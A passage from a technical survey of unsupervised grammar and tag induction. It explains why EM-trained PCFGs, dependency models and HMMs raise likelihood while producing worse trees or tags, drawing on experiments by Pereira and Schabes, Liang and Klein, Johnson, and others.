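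*Lexical Heads, Phrase Structure and the Induction of Grammar* (de Marcken, 1995) shows how the search goes wrong on an even simpler corpus, which has 1,000 three-word sentences with eight possible words in each position. Twelve of de Marcken's twenty runs ended in a grammar with 2.648 bits per word, worse than the 2.570 that the other eight reached.

He traced this to the first iteration, when all the simple trees for a sentence are about equally probable. Each rule is therefore weighted by how many of the trees contain it, regardless of how much it contributes to prediction. Only three rules occur in more than one tree. The inferior tree that EM usually settles on contains two of them, while each of the best trees contains one, so the inferior tree becomes more probable early on. EM then keeps strengthening whichever tree is most probable. Moving to a better one would require three rules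 to change together, which EM cannot do through small improvements.

Carroll and Charniak's second experiment made the search easier by forbidding certain dependents. They started with a table that allowed only the combinations found in the true grammar, and the program recovered that grammar by the time it had seen sentences of about 14 words. They then relaxed the table bit by bit and found that only six prohibitions were necessary:

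- A pronoun may not take a verb.
- A determiner may not take a noun or an adjective.
- An adjective may not take a noun or a determiner.
- A relative word such as "which" may not take a noun.

Most of these restrictions prevent a determiner, an adjective or a relative word from being treated as the head of a noun phrase, a mistake similar to the one in the five-sentence corpus. The list is short, and a linguist would find it plausible. But Carroll and Charniak arrived at it by checking each run against a grammar they already knew, which is impossible for a language whose grammar has yet to be learned.

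### Raw and bracketed sentences

Real text has no known true grammar to score. A treebank contains trees, but nobody knows which rule probabilities generated the sentences, or whether any did. When Chen used the inside-outside algorithm to train a grammar on tag sequences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the grammar scored 3.93 bits per tag, much worse than the 3.01 of a model that predicts each tag from the five before it. He had no score for an ideal grammar to compare with these.

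Artificial text comes from a grammar of the same type as the learner's, so, given enough of it, a wrong grammar can fit as well as the one that generated it but no better. English does not follow the independence assumptions of a PCFG, so a grammar with the wrong trees may predict it better than one with the right trees. Detecting this requires real text and a treebank to check the trees against.

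Pereira and Schabes (1992), in *Inside-Outside Reestimation from Partially Bracketed Corpora*, ran the comparison on ATIS, a corpus of transcripts of people asking a computer about flights. They used 700 of its 770 sentences for training and the other 70 for testing. The grammar took part-of-speech tags as input and started with all 4,095 possible rules over 15 phrase symbols and 48 tags, with random probabilities.

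They trained it once on the raw tag sequences and once with the treebank's brackets added. For the bracketed version, their only change to the algorithm was to assign an inside probability of zero to any stretch of words that crosses a bracket. EM then distributes its counts only over trees compatible with the brackets. The brackets carry no labels, so the learner still has to infer which phrases are of the same kind.

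After 75 iterations, the two grammars fitted the raw training text almost equally well:

| Training | Cross-entropy, bits per tag | Bracketing accuracy on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.95 | 37.35% |
| Bracketed | 2.97 | 90.36% |

Bracketing accuracy here is the share of predicted phrases that do not cross a phrase in the treebank. It is more lenient than F1 because a predicted phrase that the annotators left out still counts as correct if it crosses nothing, so a score of 37% is even worse than it would be under F1. Over the 75 iterations, the raw grammar's cross-entropy fell from above 4 bits, but its accuracy did not improve overall.

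A grammar that learns from raw text tends to make phrases of words that often occur next to each other, such as a noun and the full stop after it, or a pronoun and the verb after it. In "Tell me about the public transportation from SFO to San Francisco", the raw grammar wrongly grouped "to" with "San" and "Francisco" with the full stop.

The grammar with the wrong trees scores slightly better here, unlike Carroll and Charniak's first grammar. The difference of 0.02 bits per word adds up to more than a hundred bits over some 6,900 training words, so a search that compared the two grammars by likelihood would have rejected the bracketed one. This does not prove that the grammar with the highest likelihood on this text has bad trees. EM fitted the bracketed grammar's probabilities to the bracketed text, and further training on raw text would have raised its likelihood, perhaps above the other's.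 Pereira and Schabes do not report such a run.

Pereira and Schabes also repeated Lari and Young's palindrome experiment, where raw training plainly failed because of the search. Its cross-entropy stayed near the starting value, at 1.44 bits per letter after 40 iterations, while bracketed training reached 0.88 after 21. With a couple of other starting points and training samples, however, raw training ended with a somewhat better cross-entropy than bracketed training. Its bracketing accuracy was between 15% and 69% in every case, while bracketed training scored above 90%.

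The 37% figure for ATIS depends on the rules the learner starts with. De Marcken ran a similar comparison on a larger portion of the corpus, using 2,550 rules in which each phrase takes its category from one of its parts. Training on unbracketed text raised accuracy from about 50% to 72.7%, while training on bracketed text reached 88.5%. The grammar trained on unbracketed text had simply become right-branching except for the final punctuation, which makes its improvement less interesting.

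On test sentences, de Marcken's raw grammar predicted words slightly better than his bracketed one, with a perplexity of 92.9 against 95.2. On the training text, it did slightly worse, with 56.3 against 55.7, although raw training optimizes only the fit to that text. This suggests that the search missed a better-fitting grammar with better trees. However, de Marcken removed all but the 500 most probable rules before measuring, which may also explain such a small difference.

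Schabes, Roth and Osborne (1993), in *Parsing the Wall Street Journal with the Inside-Outside Algorithm*, provide evidence that a PCFG over tags can represent good trees. They trained the same kind of grammar, again with 4,095 rules and random starting probabilities, on 1,042 bracketed newspaper sentences of fewer than 15 words. The table gives the share of phrases that do not cross phrases in the treebank.

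| Length of test sentences | Learned grammar | Right-branching trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 words | 94.4% | 76% |
| 0–15 words | 90.2% | 70% |
| 10–19 words | 82.5% | 63% |
| 20–30 words | 71.5% | 50% |

Where the annotators had left a phrase flat, Schabes and colleagues added right-branching structure before training, which gave the learner some extra help. Even so, the model can evidently represent fairly good trees for news text, and EM can find them when brackets rule out most of the alternatives. Schabes and colleagues did not train the model on raw text, so we can't tell directly from the experiment which trees it would have learned from likelihood alone.

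Schabes and colleagues also tested a grammar read directly from the treebank's trees. It did much worse than the right-branching trees, and the share of its phrases that were correct never exceeded 46%. Such a grammar is therefore a poor substitute for the true grammar that artificial corpora provide.

### Why likelihood groups the wrong words

De Marcken's explanation starts with the phrase "walking on ice", which linguists group as (walking (on ice)), partly because "on ice" can move as a unit. One can say "it is on ice that I walked", but cannot move "walking on" in the same way.

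A statistical grammar has a different reason for making a phrase, which is that words in the same phrase help to predict each other. The relevant quantity is their mutual information I, the number of bits by which knowing one word reduces the uncertainty about the other. In a simple model where only the two words grouped first can influence each other, the cost of the three words is the sum of their separate costs H minus one such saving:

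- (walking (on ice)): H(walking) + H(on) + H(ice) − I(on, ice)
- ((walking on) ice): H(walking) + H(on) + H(ice) − I(walking, on)

The second grouping needs fewer bits whenever the verb and the preposition predict each other better than the preposition and the noun do. De Marcken expects this to be usual in English, because verbs tend to occur with particular prepositions, while almost any noun can follow "on". Suppose that, with the values from his three-word artificial corpus, each word takes 3 bits by itself, the verb and preposition share 1 bit, and the preposition and noun share 0.188 bits. The linguist's grouping then takes 8.81 bits and the second takes 8.

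De Marcken gives no measured values for English, so his argument rests on a plausible guess about verbs and prepositions. The argument does fit the errors that Pereira and Schabes found, where the raw grammar joined neighbors that often occur together. Letters and words often appear side by side without belonging to the same unit. As another example, de Marcken cites a 1968 program by Olivier that learned a vocabulary from text without spaces. One of the words it learned was "edby", from sentences such as "She was passed by the runner".

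If this is right, the problem lies partly in what the model allows a phrase to express, and de Marcken proposed that each phrase carry its head word. The model then treats "on ice" as "on" when relating it to the verb, so the grouping (walking (on ice)) can save both I(walking, on) and I(on, ice). No wrong grouping beats it under this model, although three of the alternatives he considers tie with it on the three words alone.

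When he added head words to the ATIS grammar, test perplexity fell from 92.9 to 72.1, but bracketing accuracy after raw training rose only from 72.7% to 74.8%. He suspected that EM had missed the best grammar or that the corpus was too small for statistics about pairs of words. He recommended models that link heads directly, without phrases. Klein and Manning's DMV, published nine years later, is of this general type, though it links tags rather than words.

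Training on raw text sometimes improves the trees. Briscoe and Waegner started with a hand-written grammar and automatically added rules that followed a few general principles, such as that a noun phrase must contain a noun. The hand-written rules began with higher probabilities than the added ones. In a later experiment that they summarize, Waegner trained such a grammar for five iterations on about 5,000 tagged sentences without brackets. Recall of the treebank's phrases rose from 50.1% to 62.5%, and precision from 36.8% to 42.6%.

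The higher starting probabilities were not essential. When Waegner used only the hand-written rules and gave them random probabilities, recall still rose from 58.3% to 66.3%, although this grammar could parse little more than half of the test sentences. Its rules already excluded most of the groupings that the unrestricted grammars had learned, so training had fewer ways to raise likelihood while making the trees worse.

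## What EM changes when it starts from the correct analyses

Pereira and Schabes' experiment did not show whether the grammar trained on raw text produced bad trees because of the search or because of the likelihood itself. To separate such causes, Liang and Klein divided the failures of unsupervised learning into four types of error. They then started EM from parameters estimated from treebank counts to see how training changed initially correct analyses.

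### Four errors

Let p* be the true joint distribution of sentences and their structures. Let L(θ) be the average log-likelihood over an unlimited supply of sentences from p*, and L̂(θ) the average over the sentences in the training corpus. Four parameter settings matter:

- θ₁* maximizes L and, among all the settings that do, predicts structures best.
- θ₂* is any setting that maximizes L.
- θ̂ maximizes L̂.
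- θ̂_EM is the setting where EM ends up.

Each error is the gap between two neighbors in this sequence, which begins with p* itself.

| Error | Gap | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | p* to θ₁* | A model whose best fit to the words also gives the right structures |
| Identifiability | θ₁* to θ₂* | Some way to break ties in favor of the right structures |
| Estimation | θ₂* to θ̂ | Unlimited text |
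| Optimization | θ̂ to θ̂_EM | A perfect search |

The size of a gap is the expected error from using one distribution to predict structures for sentences that the other generated.

Approximation error includes whatever the model cannot represent, such as agreement between distant words. It can also include error from choosing parameters by the probability of the words alone. θ₁* is not necessarily the model's best setting for parsing, and counting in annotated text may give one closer to p*.

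Most of the failures described so far fit in the table. Carroll and Charniak's five-sentence corpus, where two grammars tie, shows identifiability error, and the version with one sentence repeated by chance shows estimation error. Their larger experiment involved optimization error, as did Lari and Young's palindromes and the twelve runs in which de Marcken's grammar got stuck. Merialdo's falling curves suggest approximation error, perhaps with some overfitting, which would count as estimation error. Pereira and Schabes' raw grammar could show either approximation or optimization error.

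### EM leaves the treebank's parameters

Liang and Klein used the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank to count starting parameters for three models.

| Model | Input | Training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HMM with 45 states | Words | 49,208, of any length |
| PCFG with 11 phrase symbols | Tags | 7,424, of up to 10 words |
| DMV | Tags | 25,523, of up to 20 words |

They then ran EM on the same sentences without the annotation. In all three models the likelihood rose and the accuracy fell. In *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (2010), Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues repeated the run for the DMV with training sets of different sentence lengths. With sentences of up to 45 words, EM lowered the model's directed accuracy by 19.1 points.

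The first iteration makes the model's mistakes worse. In the E-step, the counted model analyses the text and tallies its predictions. If the tallies match the annotators' counts, the M-step doesn't change the parameters. But if the model predicts too many adjectives, the M-step makes adjectives more probable, and the next E-step predicts even more of them.

### Tracing what replaced what

EM changes hundreds of thousands of parameters at once, so its effect on the analyses is hard to see. Liang and Klein first looked at the parameters that changed most. In the HMM, the transition probability from determiner to adjective had risen and the one from determiner to noun had fallen. After checking some sentences, they concluded that EM was retagging nouns as adjectives. This took a lot of manual work and judgement, so they built a second model, which they call a meta-model, to do it automatically.

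The meta-model compares the predictions after one iteration, R, with those after the next, R′. It divides each prediction into parts. For a PCFG, a part is a rule c, such as PP → IN NP, together with its location l, meaning the words it covers and the point where it splits them. Parts that occur in both R and R′ drop out. The meta-model then treats each remaining new part as a replacement for some old part:

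p(R′ | R) = ∏ over new parts (c′, l′) of Σ over old parts (c, l) of (1/Z) × e^(−3 d(l, l′)) × p(c′ | c, r(l, l′))

Here d is the distance between the two locations, r indicates which way the boundaries moved, and Z makes the weights of the old parts sum to one. An old part is a likely source for a new one if it is close by and the same replacement happens often elsewhere. Liang and Klein also fitted these probabilities with EM, but this likelihood has no local optima to get stuck in. The fit gives an expected count for each kind of replacement.

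In the HMM, one of EM's most common changes was to tag nouns as adjectives when they modified other nouns. The annotators had tagged words such as "stock-index" sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, while EM came to tag them as adjectives. Some of the lost accuracy therefore reflects inconsistent annotation. Other changes are harder to attribute to the annotation. One state initially generated only the symbol "#" but soon generated mostly proper nouns such as "Oct." and "Chapter", because they also come before numbers. A tag dictionary like Merialdo's would have prevented this.

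In the PCFG, EM moved prepositional phrases out of noun phrases and attached them higher up, to the verb. It moved adverbs modifying a whole sentence into the verb phrase and grouped infinitives such as "to fall" with prepositional phrases. It also rotated many trees so that they branched to the left. One change often led to more of the same. For example, moving some prepositional phrases up to the verb made it more probable that others would follow.

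In the DMV, EM made the number of dependents per head more uniform. For singular nouns, the variance of this number fell from 1.38 to 0.41. In a phrase like "will probably fall", the treebank attaches both "probably" and "fall" to "will". EM moved the adverb to "fall", leaving "will" with exactly one dependent on its right. A modal nearly always has a verb after it, while the adverb is optional, so the model can predict the modal's dependents almost perfectly once the adverb attaches to the verb.

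Liang and Klein conclude that EM makes the hidden structure more regular in order to explain the words better. The meta-model only counts replacements and doesn't measure how much each one adds to the likelihood, so this explanation needs separate support. For the DMV, a three-word phrase provides some of that support.

### The DMV on "DT JJ NN"

Suppose the corpus consists only of the tag sequence DT JJ NN (determiner, adjective, noun), as in "the old house". In the intended tree, the noun takes both other words as dependents. In a chain, the noun takes the adjective and the adjective takes the determiner. The table shows each tree's probability under Klein and Manning's formula. For the noun's left side, p is the probability of choosing JJ as a dependent, and c is the probability of adding another dependent after the first.

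| Decision | Chain | Intended tree |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT takes NN | 1 | 1 |
| NN stops on the right | 1 | 1 |
| NN continues on the left, with no dependent yet | 1 | 1 |
| NN chooses JJ | 1 | p |
| NN continues on the left, with one dependent | – | c |
| NN chooses DT | – | 1 − p |
| NN stops on the left | 1 | 1 − c |
| JJ stops on the right | 1 | 1 |
| JJ continues on the left | 1 | – |
| JJ chooses DT | 1 | – |
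| JJ stops on the left | 1 | 1 |
| DT stops on both sides | 1 | 1 |
| **Product** | **1** | **p(1 − p) × c(1 − c)** |

The chain never has to split a probability distribution between two outcomes, so every factor can be 1. In the intended tree, the noun generates JJ once and DT once from the same distribution. If p is the probability of JJ, these two choices contribute at most p(1 − p), which is no more than 1/4. The noun also continues once and then stops, using a single distribution in which c is the probability of continuing. That contributes c(1 − c), which is also at most 1/4. The best possible product is therefore 1/16, reached when p = c = 1/2.

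The other 15/16 goes to sequences that are not in the corpus: 1/2 to nouns with one modifier, 1/4 to nouns with three or more, and 3/16 to DT DT NN, JJ JJ NN and JJ DT NN.

EM also moves from the intended tree to the chain if the initial parameters give the chain any probability. If p = c = 1/2 and the adjective initially takes a determiner on its left 1% of the time, that figure rises to 4% after one iteration, then to 14%, 44%, 86% and 99.8% over the next four. If it starts at exactly zero, EM can never raise it.

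This chain is one of five dependency trees that can reach probability 1, out of the seven possible for a three-word sentence (counting only those whose links do not cross). The two that can't are the intended tree and its mirror image, in which the determiner takes both other words as dependents. Maximum likelihood therefore rules out the intended tree, which is approximation error, and leaves a five-way tie among wrong trees, which is identifiability error.

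The intended analysis wastes less probability on real text than on this example, because real text also contains phrases such as "the house" and "old houses", which require the noun to take determiners and adjectives separately. The example explains which direction EM moves in, but the size of the effect in a newspaper corpus depends on how often each kind of phrase occurs.

### Artificial sentences from the same models

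To study the remaining errors, Liang and Klein generated artificial sentences from the parameters counted in the treebank, then tried to recover those parameters from the sentences. The model is correct for this text, so there is no approximation error.

They could not compute the global optimum θ̂ even here, so they substituted the parameters EM reached when started from counts in the annotated artificial sentences. The table gives the distance from the true HMM parameters, which is roughly the average difference between corresponding probabilities, weighted by how often the model uses them.

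| Artificial sentences | Counts from annotated text | EM started from those counts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.003–0.005 | 0.022–0.049 |
| 5,000 | 0.0006–0.0010 | 0.018–0.039 |
| 50,000 | 0.0003–0.0005 | 0.008–0.016 |
| 500,000 | 0.0001–0.0002 | 0.002–0.004 |

The figures are ranges because the states have no names, so computing the exact distance requires finding the best match between two sets of 45 states. This is too slow for an HMM, so Liang and Klein computed lower and upper bounds.

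Even when the model is right, estimation error moves EM away from the counts, but with more text EM ends closer to the truth. Yamazaki proved a related result for models with one hidden label per observation in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Distribution-Based Estimation for Latent Variables*. If the model is correct and identifiable and the search finds the right optimum, the error in the inferred labels shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

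More surprisingly, when EM started from nearly uniform parameters and had enough artificial sentences, the HMM reached about 90% accuracy and the DMV about 85%, the same as when EM started from annotated counts. The PCFG still trailed by about ten points, though Liang and Klein expected more data to narrow the gap. They suggest that a larger sample has less noise in its overall statistics, so EM can more easily pick out the main patterns, but they do not say that the local optima disappear.

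This seems to conflict with Carroll and Charniak's 300 wrong grammars, which also came from artificial text. But those runs used only about 9,000 words, and Klein and Manning mostly blamed the random starting values. In a dependency grammar, each symbol is tied to a particular tag, so EM can start from uniform probabilities without getting stuck as the toy tagger did. This better start did not make up for the model's poor fit to English, however. When Klein and Manning trained a similar grammar from a uniform start on newspaper text, it reached only 44.7% undirected accuracy, compared with 41.7% for random trees and 53.2% for linking each word to its neighbor.

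More data brought some of the same benefit on real text. As the number of *Wall Street Journal* sentences grew from 1,000 to 40,000, the HMM started from uniform values came closer in accuracy to the one started from the treebank. But the HMM started from the treebank had lost accuracy during training.

### Which models can sentences pin down?

In *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012) asked which parsing models have exact ties between parameter settings that even infinite text can't break. They call a model identifiable if, for almost every choice of true parameters, only finitely many settings give the same observable probabilities. The definition has to allow more than one setting because renaming the hidden states never changes the probability of a sentence.

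One of their examples is a dependency model in which a head chooses left and right dependents from the same distribution, and either word of a two-word sentence is equally likely to be the head. The probability of the sentence "a b" is then

½ × P(b is the head) × P(b takes a) + ½ × P(a is the head) × P(a takes b)

The sentence "b a" has the same probability, so the text determines only the sum of the two terms, and any split between them fits equally well. With d different words, the model has d² − 1 free parameters, but the text supplies only d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent facts. For eight words, these numbers are 63 and 35. Three-word sentences add enough information to remove the ambiguity.

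Comparing totals like this does not always work, because some of the facts may be redundant. So Hsu and colleagues wrote a program that picks parameters at random and computes how much each observable probability changes when each parameter changes slightly. If some combination of small parameter changes leaves every observable probability the same, the model is not identifiable. They proved that a single random point gives the right answer with probability 1. The observable probabilities are polynomials in the parameters, so what holds at a random point holds almost everywhere.

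| Model | Identifiable from sentences alone? |
|---|---|
| PCFG | No, for sentences of three, four or five words |
| PCFG that chooses the two parts of a phrase independently | Yes, from three words |
| Simple dependency models | Yes, from three words |
| HMM | Yes, from three words |

The theorem covers the method, but the results for the parsing models come from running it with vocabularies of two to eight words. Hsu and colleagues believe the PCFG fails at every sentence length, but they did not prove it. For HMMs, they also give a proof by hand, which assumes at least as many different words as states.

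These results don't settle whether the DMV is identifiable, because the parsing models in the table draw the shape of each tree uniformly at random, whereas in the DMV the shape depends on the stopping probabilities. An identifiable model can also still have approximation error, since even its unique best fit to English may have the wrong trees.

The negative result for PCFGs holds for almost every choice of parameters, but it has exceptions. Clark and Fijalkow, in *Consistent unsupervised estimators for anchored PCFGs*, give an algorithm that recovers the correct grammar from enough sentences if the grammar meets three conditions. The main one is that every phrase symbol has an "anchor", a word that no other symbol produces directly. The other two limit ambiguity. Grammars that meet all three make up a negligible share of PCFGs, so they do not contradict the negative result. Clark and Fijalkow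 concede that the anchor condition is too strong for English, where no single word can stand in for a clause.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, still describe progress on learning PCFGs without trees as limited. They found that neural networks can learn certain artificial grammars from a moderate number of examples, but the training data included the symbol at the top of each sentence's tree.

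### Is the global optimum bad too?

Call the parameters counted in the treebank θ̂_gen and the setting that EM reaches from them θ̂_gen-EM. Their likelihoods are ordered:

L̂(θ̂_gen) ≤ L̂(θ̂_gen-EM) ≤ L̂(θ̂)

On the real corpora, accuracy was lower at the second setting than at the first. As in Merialdo's runs from full annotation, neither a search that stopped too early nor a tie can explain the drop. Estimation error could in principle explain it, but EM moved the parameters only slightly in the artificial runs with 50,000 sentences, about as many as the HMM had for real text. Liang and Klein do not report how far EM moved the parameters on real text, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

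Nobody in these experiments measured the accuracy of θ̂, and it might produce better trees than either of the settings tested. Checking would require searching the whole parameter space. Gormley and Eisner (2013), in *Nonconvex Global Optimization for Latent-Variable Models*, propose a branch-and-bound search, which divides the space into regions and discards those that cannot contain the best setting. It would find the global optimum if it ran long enough. If stopped early, it gives the best setting found so far and an upper bound on the optimum's value.

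Spitkovsky and colleagues removed sentences from the treebank for as long as EM still moved away from the counted parameters. This left three sentences, few enough to compare settings by hand: "Marvin Alisky", "Braniff declined" and "Victoria, Texas". The annotation makes "Alisky" the head of the first and "Victoria" the head of the third, but the DMV's input is only tags, so both are pairs of proper nouns. One of the five proper nouns has a dependent on its left and one has a dependent on its right, so the counted probability is 1/5 for each side. Another setting raises the left probability to 2/5 and lowers the right to zero, which makes "Texas" the head of "Victoria".

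| | Counted parameters | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Braniff declined" | 0.213 | 0.200 |
| Probability of each pair of names | 0.137 | 0.160 |
| Likelihood of the corpus | 0.00398 | 0.00512 |

Here even a perfect search for the maximum likelihood would not select the counted parameters. But the rival parameters parse just as accurately on average. They get four of the six links right every time, while the counted parameters give the two analyses of a pair of names equal probability and also average four.

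This failure depends on a corpus that leaves out most of what the model generates, though Spitkovsky and colleagues present it as one that occurs even when the model is right. Under the counted parameters, 65% of the model's sentences would have either one word or more than two, and the corpus contains none of these. If the corpus included them in the right proportions, no other parameter setting could have a higher expected log-likelihood. Training the DMV only on sentences of up to ten words, as researchers often do, creates a milder version of the same problem.

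## Why EM spreads words too evenly across tags

Liang and Klein's HMM started from the treebank's parameters, and EM moved it away from them. Johnson studied the more usual case, in which the learner starts with almost no information. He gave it no tag dictionary, so any state could generate any word. EM's states differed markedly from the treebank's tags in how many words each one held.

### Fifty states of similar size

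Johnson trained a first-order HMM, in which each state depends only on the previous one, on the words of the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. The model had 50 states, slightly more than the treebank's 45 tags. He ran EM from ten random starting points for 1,000 iterations each, and each run took about two and a half days. He then scored the states that the trained model assigned to the same text.

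In the treebank, six tags cover more than 55% of the tokens: singular nouns, prepositions, proper nouns, determiners, adjectives and plural nouns. EM spread the words much more evenly over its states. Its average accuracy was 0.40 under 1-to-1 mapping and 0.62 under many-to-1 mapping. Johnson attributes the gap to several states corresponding to the same frequent tag, since only many-to-1 mapping can match all of them to that tag.

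If all 50 states were the same size, each would hold 2% of the text. Under 1-to-1 matching, correctly tagged words from the six frequent tags could then make up at most 12% of the text, instead of 55%. The less frequent tags cover the other 45% of the text, so accuracy could not exceed 57%, even if no state mixed words with different tags.

### What likelihood gains from splitting a category

An invented corpus of 100 sentences illustrates why a higher likelihood can go with a more even spread of words across states. In 96 of the sentences, a first name (Anna or Paul) is followed by a surname (Brown or Green) and the word "spoke", and the four possible full names are equally common. The other four sentences each consist of the single word "ouch".

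Suppose an HMM has three states. It can use them as intended, for proper nouns, verbs and interjections. Or it can split the proper nouns into first names and surnames and put "spoke" and "ouch" together in the third state. With the best parameters for each choice, the results are:

| | Intended states | Split states |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each sentence with a name | 0.0150 | 0.2304 |
| Probability of "ouch" | 0.0400 | 0.0016 |
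| Bits needed to encode the corpus | 600 | 240 |
| Words in each state | 192, 96, 4 | 96, 96, 100 |

The first row comes from 0.96 × ¼ × ½ × ¼ × ½ for the intended states and 0.96 × ½ × ½ × 0.96 for the split ones. Splitting the names saves two bits per name, or 384 bits over 192 names. One bit comes from choosing between two names instead of four, and the other from knowing whether a second name follows. Giving up the separate state for "ouch" adds back only 24 bits, because the word is rare.

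The split also makes the three states almost equal in size. Its many-to-1 accuracy is 98.6%, since only "ouch" gets the wrong tag. Its 1-to-1 accuracy is 65.8%, because one of the two name states has no tag left to match.

Brown, deSouza and colleagues, in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, give a general formula for models in which every word belongs to exactly one class. In a long text, the average log-likelihood per word is

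L = −H(w) + I(c₁, c₂)

H(w) is the entropy of the word frequencies, which doesn't depend on the classes. I(c₁, c₂) is the mutual information between the classes of adjacent words. Likelihood is therefore highest for the classes that best predict the classes next to them.

This mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the classes, which is highest when all classes are equally common. The limit is lower for a model that puts most of the text into a few large classes. Equally common classes don't guarantee a high likelihood, though, because a class that is unrelated to its neighbors adds no mutual information.

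The formula also implies that splitting a category into two classes adds at most 2p bits per word, where p is the share of the text the category covers. That allows one bit for each neighbor of each word in the category. The limit is 0.2 bits per word for a category that covers a tenth of the text, and 0.0002 for one that covers a ten-thousandth. Johnson's HMM lets a word occur in several states, so the formula applies to it only approximately.

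Real text shows the same preference. In *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006) used likelihood to decide how many states to give each treebank category. They repeatedly split every state in two, ran EM on the treebank's trees, and undid the half of the splits whose removal reduced the likelihood least. After six rounds, proper nouns had 62 states, adjectives 58, plural nouns 57 and singular nouns 56, while interjections, list-item labels and symbols still had one each. In a smaller grammar, inspected after four rounds, proper nouns had separate states for first names, months and initials.

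Splitting a category raises likelihood most when the category is both frequent and varied. The comma is very common, but its tag also kept a single state because it has almost no variation to split.

Such splits can even improve tagging. Huang, Eidelman and Harper (2009), in *Improving A Simple Bigram HMM Part-of-Speech Tagger by Latent Annotation and Self-Training*, applied the method to a first-order HMM for Chinese. It split the noun and verb tags heavily and the interjection tag hardly at all, and accuracy rose from 92.25% to 94.53%. But their training text had hand-annotated tags, so every new state belonged to a known tag that the tagger could output. When an HMM is trained on words alone, its states have no labels to show which ones belong together. It also has a fixed number of states, so splitting the nouns leaves fewer for everything else.

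### Fewer states and sparser states

If the even distribution lowers 1-to-1 accuracy, making it less even should help. Johnson tried this in two ways, by reducing the number of states and by replacing EM with variational Bayes, a similar procedure that can include a preference for using few options (here expressed as a Dirichlet prior).

The last column of the table shows how much the entropy of the states exceeds the entropy of the treebank's tags. It follows from two conditional entropies that Johnson reports, probably in bits. A positive value means the words are spread more widely over the states than over the tags.

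| Training | States | 1-to-1 | Many-to-1 | Excess entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 50 | 0.40 | 0.62 | +0.96 |
| EM | 40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | +0.71 |
| EM | 25 | 0.46 | 0.56 | +0.14 |
| EM | 10 | 0.41 | 0.43 | −1.16 |
| Variational Bayes, best 1-to-1 result | 50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Both changes raised 1-to-1 accuracy by six or seven points, as the diagnosis predicts, but many-to-1 accuracy fell by six points with 25 states and by twelve with variational Bayes. Two other settings of the variational method left the distribution nearly as wide as EM's (+0.91) and scored much like EM, with 1-to-1 accuracy of 0.42 and many-to-1 accuracy of 0.60. Gao and Johnson, in *A Comparison of Bayesian Estimators for Unsupervised Hidden Markov Model POS Taggers*, later found that the results of such comparisons depend largely on the amount of text and the number of states.

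Some of this improvement could come simply from having fewer states. With 25 equal states, each would hold 4% of the text, and the ceiling on 1-to-1 accuracy would rise from 57% to 69% without any state becoming purer. In practice, knowing a word's state left more uncertainty about its tag than before (2.05, up from 1.75). The variational runs also used fewer states, because they left some of their 50 empty. Johnson calls both remedies relatively crude for this reason. They show that EM used too many states for the frequent tags, but not that the remaining states matched real parts of speech any better.

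### Accuracy falls, then recovers

In Johnson's runs, accuracy often fell after the first few iterations, as it had in many of Merialdo's and Elworthy's. But after about 100 iterations it began to improve more or less steadily. For most of the training, it rose along with the likelihood, which was still increasing after several hundred iterations.

This complicates the idea that accuracy simply falls as EM raises likelihood. It also limits the advice to stop early, which came from experiments that used a dictionary and often a good starting model. Without either, stopping after ten iterations could have meant stopping near the lowest accuracy. Changes in accuracy of around five points still occurred after several hundred iterations.

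The even distribution does not explain the recovery. Johnson compares the sizes of the states only for trained models, so it is unclear whether they became more or less equal as accuracy rose. The runs also ended with widely different 1-to-1 accuracies, from 0.38 to 0.45. The best run came close to the average for 25 states, so someone comparing single runs could easily have missed the effect of the number of states.

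Johnson did not consider the final average of 0.40 especially poor, which was close to the 0.413 that Haghighi and Klein had reported for a more complex model with many additional features.

### Fixing the tag frequencies

A tag dictionary reduces the problem but does not remove it. Two years before Johnson's paper, Wang and Schuurmans, in *Improved Estimation for Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging*, trained a first-order HMM with a dictionary listing every tag each word has in the treebank. Starting from uniform probabilities, EM reduced the error on test text from 34.1% to 18.7%, but the tag frequencies in its output were far from the true ones.

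The worst case was LS, the tag for list-item labels such as "1" or "b". The model used it 72 times too often because it gave this tag to every "a", including the article. The dictionary allowed LS for "a" because "a" can label an item in a list. LS in effect became a second determiner tag. EM had used a rare category's state to split a frequent category, as it did with the names in the invented corpus.

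Wang and Schuurmans therefore required the model to keep a given frequency π for each tag. They left the E-step alone and added a condition to the M-step for the transition probabilities:

Σ over s of π(s) × p(t | s) = π(t), for every tag t

If the tags have the required frequencies at one position, they have the same frequencies at the next. The condition has no closed-form solution, but a numerical routine solved it in less than a second per iteration.

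| Tag frequencies | Error, full dictionary | Error, rare tags removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 18.7% | 6.2% |
| Fixed at the treebank's values | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Fixed at values estimated without tagged text | 14.1% | 6.0% |

With the full dictionary, the true frequencies halved the error. Frequencies estimated from the dictionary and from similarities between words in a large amount of raw text gave half that improvement. In the last column, the dictionary omitted tags that a word takes less than 10% of the time, and the constraint made little difference. Much of its benefit probably came from preventing the misuse of rare tags, which the shorter dictionary already ruled out.

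Merialdo had also held the tag frequencies fixed and gained almost nothing, but his model started from hand-tagged text, so its frequencies were already about right. Wang and Schuurmans started from uniform probabilities and had much more to correct.

This is a more direct test than reducing the number of states, because the set of tags stays the same. But it requires named tags, since without a dictionary, as Johnson points out, there is no known frequency to assign to each state.

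### From a symptom to a cause

One can still impose the general shape of the distribution without knowing which state is which. In *Improved Unsupervised POS Induction Using Intrinsic Clustering Quality and a Zipfian Constraint*, Reichart, Fattal and Rappoport (2010) forced the number of different words per class to follow Zipf's law, which makes a few classes large and most small. They used a tagger by Alexander Clark that puts all occurrences of a word in one class.

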